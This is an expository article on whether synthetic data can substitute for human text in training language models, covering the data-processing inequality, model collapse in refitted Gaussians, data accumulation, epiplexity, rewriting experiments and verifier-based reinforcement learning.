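Let W stand for what a developer wants to learn about the source of human text, such as the true probability of each next token. Let X be the corpus, and let Y be text that a model writes after training on X. The mutual information I(W; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. If Y depends on W only through X, then

$$I(W;Y)\le I(W;X)\quad\text{and}\quad I(W;X,Y)=I(W;X)$$

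The first statement is the data-processing inequality. The second follows from the same assumption and means that the corpus and the generated text together are no more informative about W than the corpus alone. Random choices during training or sampling don't change this, because they are independent of W.

This limits what any method can guarantee. In linear regression, for example, no method can guarantee an estimation error below σ²k/n, even if it fits a model, draws a billion artificial samples from it and trains on the real and artificial data together. In that sense, Miñoza and colleagues are right to treat n as capped once the human text runs out.

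But training can leave much of the useful information in a corpus unused. For example, distilling an ensemble into a single model improved that model without new human text. The inequality doesn't apply if the generator learned from other data or if something outside the model checks its output. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a training loop with such an outside signal "information-open" and argues that improvement can continue only while the signal carries relevant information that the model lacks.

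### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

Model collapse is the loss of quality that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. The simplest example uses a Gaussian distribution with variance σ². Draw n samples and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, so that its variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, which makes this estimate too small on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. Now draw n samples from the fitted Gaussian, discard the old ones and fit again. After t generations,

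$$\mathbb E[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\sigma^2$$

With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and to 0.7% after 500. Each fit is computed exactly and the class of Gaussians contains the true distribution, so there is no optimisation or approximation error. The collapse here comes from estimation error, which builds up because each generation carries forward the errors of the earlier ones and adds its own.

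Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved a related result for the unbiased estimate of the variance, which divides by n − 1. With this estimate, the expected variance stays constant, but the variance goes to zero with probability one. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1 but whose logarithm averages about −1/(n − 1). In a typical run with 100 samples, the variance shrinks by about 1% per generation, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant.

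When models are trained on data generated by earlier models, rare events disappear first. An event with probability 1/n is missing from a sample of size n about 37% of the time, and a model that copies the sample's frequencies can then never produce it again. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) reports that Gaussian approximations miss this kind of loss over a limited number of generations.

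Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. The models got worse at predicting the original text, but only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data. The researchers generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, so beam search itself would have removed some rare wording.

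### Keeping the old data

Developers have no reason to delete their human text when they train on generated text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested both replacing the original data with generated data and adding generated data to them. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of children's stories, and each generation of models wrote a new dataset of the same size. The loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when they were added. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are larger models, had written the original stories that served as real data.

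The Gaussian shows why keeping the data helps. By generation i, the newest samples make up only 1/i of the total, so they add only 1/i² as much squared error as they would alone. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, give the exact limit of the expected variance:

$$\mathbb E[\sigma_t^2]\to\sigma^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

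This is 98.4% of the original variance for n = 100 and 84% for n = 10. The table compares the options for n = 100, in units of σ². In the third row, generation i draws 100i samples.

| Training data | Generations | Expected variance | Expected squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 real samples | 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 100 new samples, old ones discarded | 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| A growing number of new samples, old ones discarded | 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
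| All samples so far | 100 | 0.984 | 0.016 |

Accumulation limits the damage, but fitting once to the real samples is still the best of the four. Generated samples reduce neither estimation error nor optimisation error here, because maximum likelihood already uses the real samples well.

The procedure in the third row only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the variance goes to zero unless the number of new samples grows faster than linearly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in linear regression. When old data are discarded, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the dataset stays the same size, and in proportion to the logarithm of that number if the dataset grows linearly.

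Later work has qualified the reassuring result. A developer with limited computation can train on only part of a growing pool. Kazdan and colleagues found that the loss then rises more than it does when training on the whole pool, but usually levels off. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs families of distributions that maximum likelihood can learn from real data, but for which repeated fitting quickly leads to collapse even when all the data accumulate. *Position* (2025), however, argues that collapse need not follow when the share of real data falls towards zero, because keeping that share above zero is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

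Kazdan and colleagues also found that a small amount of synthetic data can lower the loss when real data are scarce, but that any amount raises it when real data are plentiful. In one of their settings, the model places a small bump of probability on every data point. Synthetic points filled the gaps between the real ones, which smoothed the model's estimate and reduced the estimation error of a crude method.

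### What a learner with limited computation can gain

The inequality concerns what someone with unlimited computing power could infer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure what a learner can extract in a limited time T. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that time, they choose the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]$$

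The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity*, the structure that this learner can find, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to the learner.

Unlike Shannon information, time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can both increase when a computer transforms existing data. For example, a good pseudorandom generator can stretch 256 random bits into a million. The output's Shannon entropy is still at most 256 bits, but no practical learner can distinguish the output from a million coin flips. Its time-bounded entropy is therefore nearly a million bits, and its epiplexity is close to zero.

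Finzi and colleagues tested whether computation can also produce structure by training language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update by a fixed rule. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later. They learned one rule almost immediately and made no progress on another. On a third, rule 54, the loss kept falling as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so a learner with unlimited computing power would find almost nothing to learn in any of them.

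Even reordering data can affect how much structure models learn from it. When records of the same chess games put the final position before the moves instead of after them, the moves became harder to predict, but the models learned more structure.

These results explain how generated data can be useful without violating the inequality, but they don't predict how useful a particular dataset will be. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, whether or not that structure helps with a given task, and learning rule 54 presumably teaches a model little about the source of human text. For text, the relevant case is a corpus that implies something the model failed to learn. If a corpus explains long multiplication only a few times, for example, a generator could write out a million worked examples, which might help a language model even though an unlimited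 learner wouldn't need them.

Such an improvement can come from a reduction in either of two errors. The examples reduce optimisation error if they help training find a solution that fits the corpus better. They reduce estimation error if they steer the model towards a function that fits the corpus no better but predicts new text better.

### Experiments with rewritten text

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages as clear, encyclopaedic prose or as questions and answers. At large data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than ordinary web text alone. Training on only rewritten text was no faster than training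 on ordinary web text. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%, and using a model larger than about 8 billion parameters to do the rewriting did not necessarily produce better training text.

Textbooks that the model wrote from keywords or outlines did notably worse than web text when used alone, but a mixture of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, found that models performed worse as the proportion of synthetic text in pretraining rose, so the kind of synthetic text matters.

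Kang and colleagues counted tokens processed and did not hold the amount of human text fixed. Their web text was also unfiltered, so rewriting may have helped partly by cleaning it up. The table shows results from three papers that held the amount of human text fixed: *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) and *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The baseline in every row is a model trained on repeated passes over the human text.

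| Experiment | Human tokens | Generator | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, separate rewrites | 0.2 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | Equal to 1.48 times the text |
| Kim and colleagues, inserted rationales | 0.2 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | Equal to 1.80 times the text |
| Yu and Xiong, 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion | Tuned 1-billion-parameter model | 5.2 times the effective tokens |
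| Yu and Xiong, 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | Tuned 1-billion-parameter model | 3.4 times the effective tokens |
| Yang and colleagues, smaller run | 10 billion | Model trained on the same text | 42% of the accuracy gain from 200 billion unique tokens |
| Yang and colleagues, larger run | 50 billion | Model trained on the same text | 48% of the accuracy gain from 482 billion unique tokens |

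Kim and colleagues' baseline was a regularised 300-million-parameter model like those in their ensemble experiments. With 32 rewrites of each document, the loss on fresh web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41 nats and seemed to level off. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens each, about 3.7 billion in total, and lowered the loss as much as 96 million fresh tokens would have, which is nearly 40 generated tokens for each fresh one.

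Joining all the rewrites of a document to the original in one long document raised the gain to the equivalent of 1.64 times as much text. Splitting each document into parts and inserting generated explanations of how each part leads to the next gave a larger gain, equivalent to 1.80 times as much. The gains from these long documents showed less sign of levelling off, mainly because the model could train for about five times as many steps before overfitting. The generated text therefore seems to work partly as a regulariser, which lowers estimation error for the original web text.

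Yu and Xiong trained their generator to produce well-written text that was faithful to the source document and focused on what the current model had not yet learned. They updated the generator whenever the model stopped improving, but saw no further gains after three rounds. Removing the reward for faithfulness reduced the gain for the 400-million-parameter model from 5.2 times to 2.1 times.

These multiples come from accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests, so they are not comparable with Kim and colleagues'. The 2-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6%, compared with 57.8% for a model trained on 69.9 billion unique tokens. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it closed only 42% of the gap between training on repeated text and training on unique text. Some of the average gain probably came from turning documents into questions and answers, which are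 more like the tests than like web text.

### Generators that have read more than the student

The Llama 3.1 models were trained on about 75,000 times as many tokens as Kim and colleagues' corpus contains. The 8B model's rewrites could include information from that training data. If they do, the inequality sets no useful limit. Yu and Xiong's generator had also been trained on other text.

Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that the gains don't come only from the generator's knowledge. A student model five times as large benefited more from the same rewrites, although it should have had less to learn from the generator. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved its factual accuracy by training on its own rewrites.

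Another of their results fits the inequality better. A model trained on the same 200 million tokens generated text without a source document to rewrite. Training on this text improved single models but did not lower the limit for large ensembles, which was 3.32 nats with the text and 3.31 without it. Llama's rewrites lowered that limit by at least 0.12 nats. Self-generated text therefore seems to give the same improvement as averaging models, while rewriting by an outside model seems to add a further one.

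Where that contribution comes from matters once all human text is in use, because no generator will then have been trained on more human text than the student could be. Yang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this situation. They found pairs of similar documents in the corpus, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to generate 75 billion tokens from 10 billion human ones. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on both. The generator learned connections between documents that ordinary training on separate documents largely misses.

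In the smaller run, the loss on held-out web text fell by about 0.10 nats, half of the 0.20 that came from unlimited unique text. In the larger run it fell by only about 0.004 nats, a sixth of the improvement from more unique text, even though the share of the accuracy gain was slightly higher than in the smaller run. The baseline made 20 passes over the human text and the smaller synthetic run only 12.5, so part of the benefit may have come from avoiding excessive repetition. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can learn more from a corpus than it does from repeated passes over the same text. The gain is a reduction in estimation or optimisation error for web text, but it was very small in the one run that processed a trillion tokens.

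Generated text can also serve the narrower purpose of lowering error on questions about the material it was generated from. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic corpus built from seed sources such as Wikipedia. Models trained on it had the highest factual accuracy in their size classes with 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than their competitors. One of them declined to answer questions on roughly 67% of the entities outside the seeds, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. To cover more entities, a developer would need more seeds.

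### Checkers, simulators and the world

There is no reason to expect a model to improve if it only learns to reproduce its own outputs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that self-improvement needs a criterion beyond the model's current output distribution. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that retraining on synthetic data does not cause collapse if an external verifier, a human or a better model, supplies information.

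Suppose that a model answers 20% of problems correctly, and that a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then 83% of the accepted answers are correct, so they are much better training data than the model's raw output. If the model is right only 1% of the time, just 16% of the answers accepted by the same checker are correct. Harder problems therefore require more accurate checkers.

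What a checker adds depends on its type. The result of a laboratory experiment is new information even for a learner with unlimited computation. A program that checks a proof or plays out a game only works out the consequences of known rules, so its benefit is the kind epiplexity describes. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess this way, starting from the rules and using no human games.

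Reinforcement learning uses such checks to train a model. The model attempts a task, receives a reward if the answer passes, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. However long the attempt, a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the two outcomes are equally likely. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the average is about 0.01 bits per attempt. Useful tasks therefore can't be too easy or too hard for the current model. *RLVE* (2025) uses environments that verify answers and adapt during training.

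*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the success rate on held-out tasks, R, to an S-shaped curve in training computation, C:

$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the amount of compute that yields half of the possible gain. The constant B determines how quickly the rest follows as compute increases. If B were 1, ten times C_mid would yield 91% of the gain and a hundred times would yield 99%. A run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely followed the predicted curve. Methods that did better at small scale sometimes did worse in projections to large scale, so choosing a recipe from small experiments can mean choosing one with a lower ceiling.

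The ceiling applies to one training recipe and one distribution of tasks. Further attempts at the same tasks mainly reduce optimisation error, while new tasks are new samples and can reduce estimation error on tasks of the same kind. Programs can generate endless arithmetic problems or games, but someone has to devise new kinds of task and a reliable way to check them, which is much easier for mathematics and code than for historical judgement or good prose.

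Neither effect lowers the estimation error for human text. A model can practise programming with a compiler without new text from people, but it can't learn from the compiler how people in a particular town speak.
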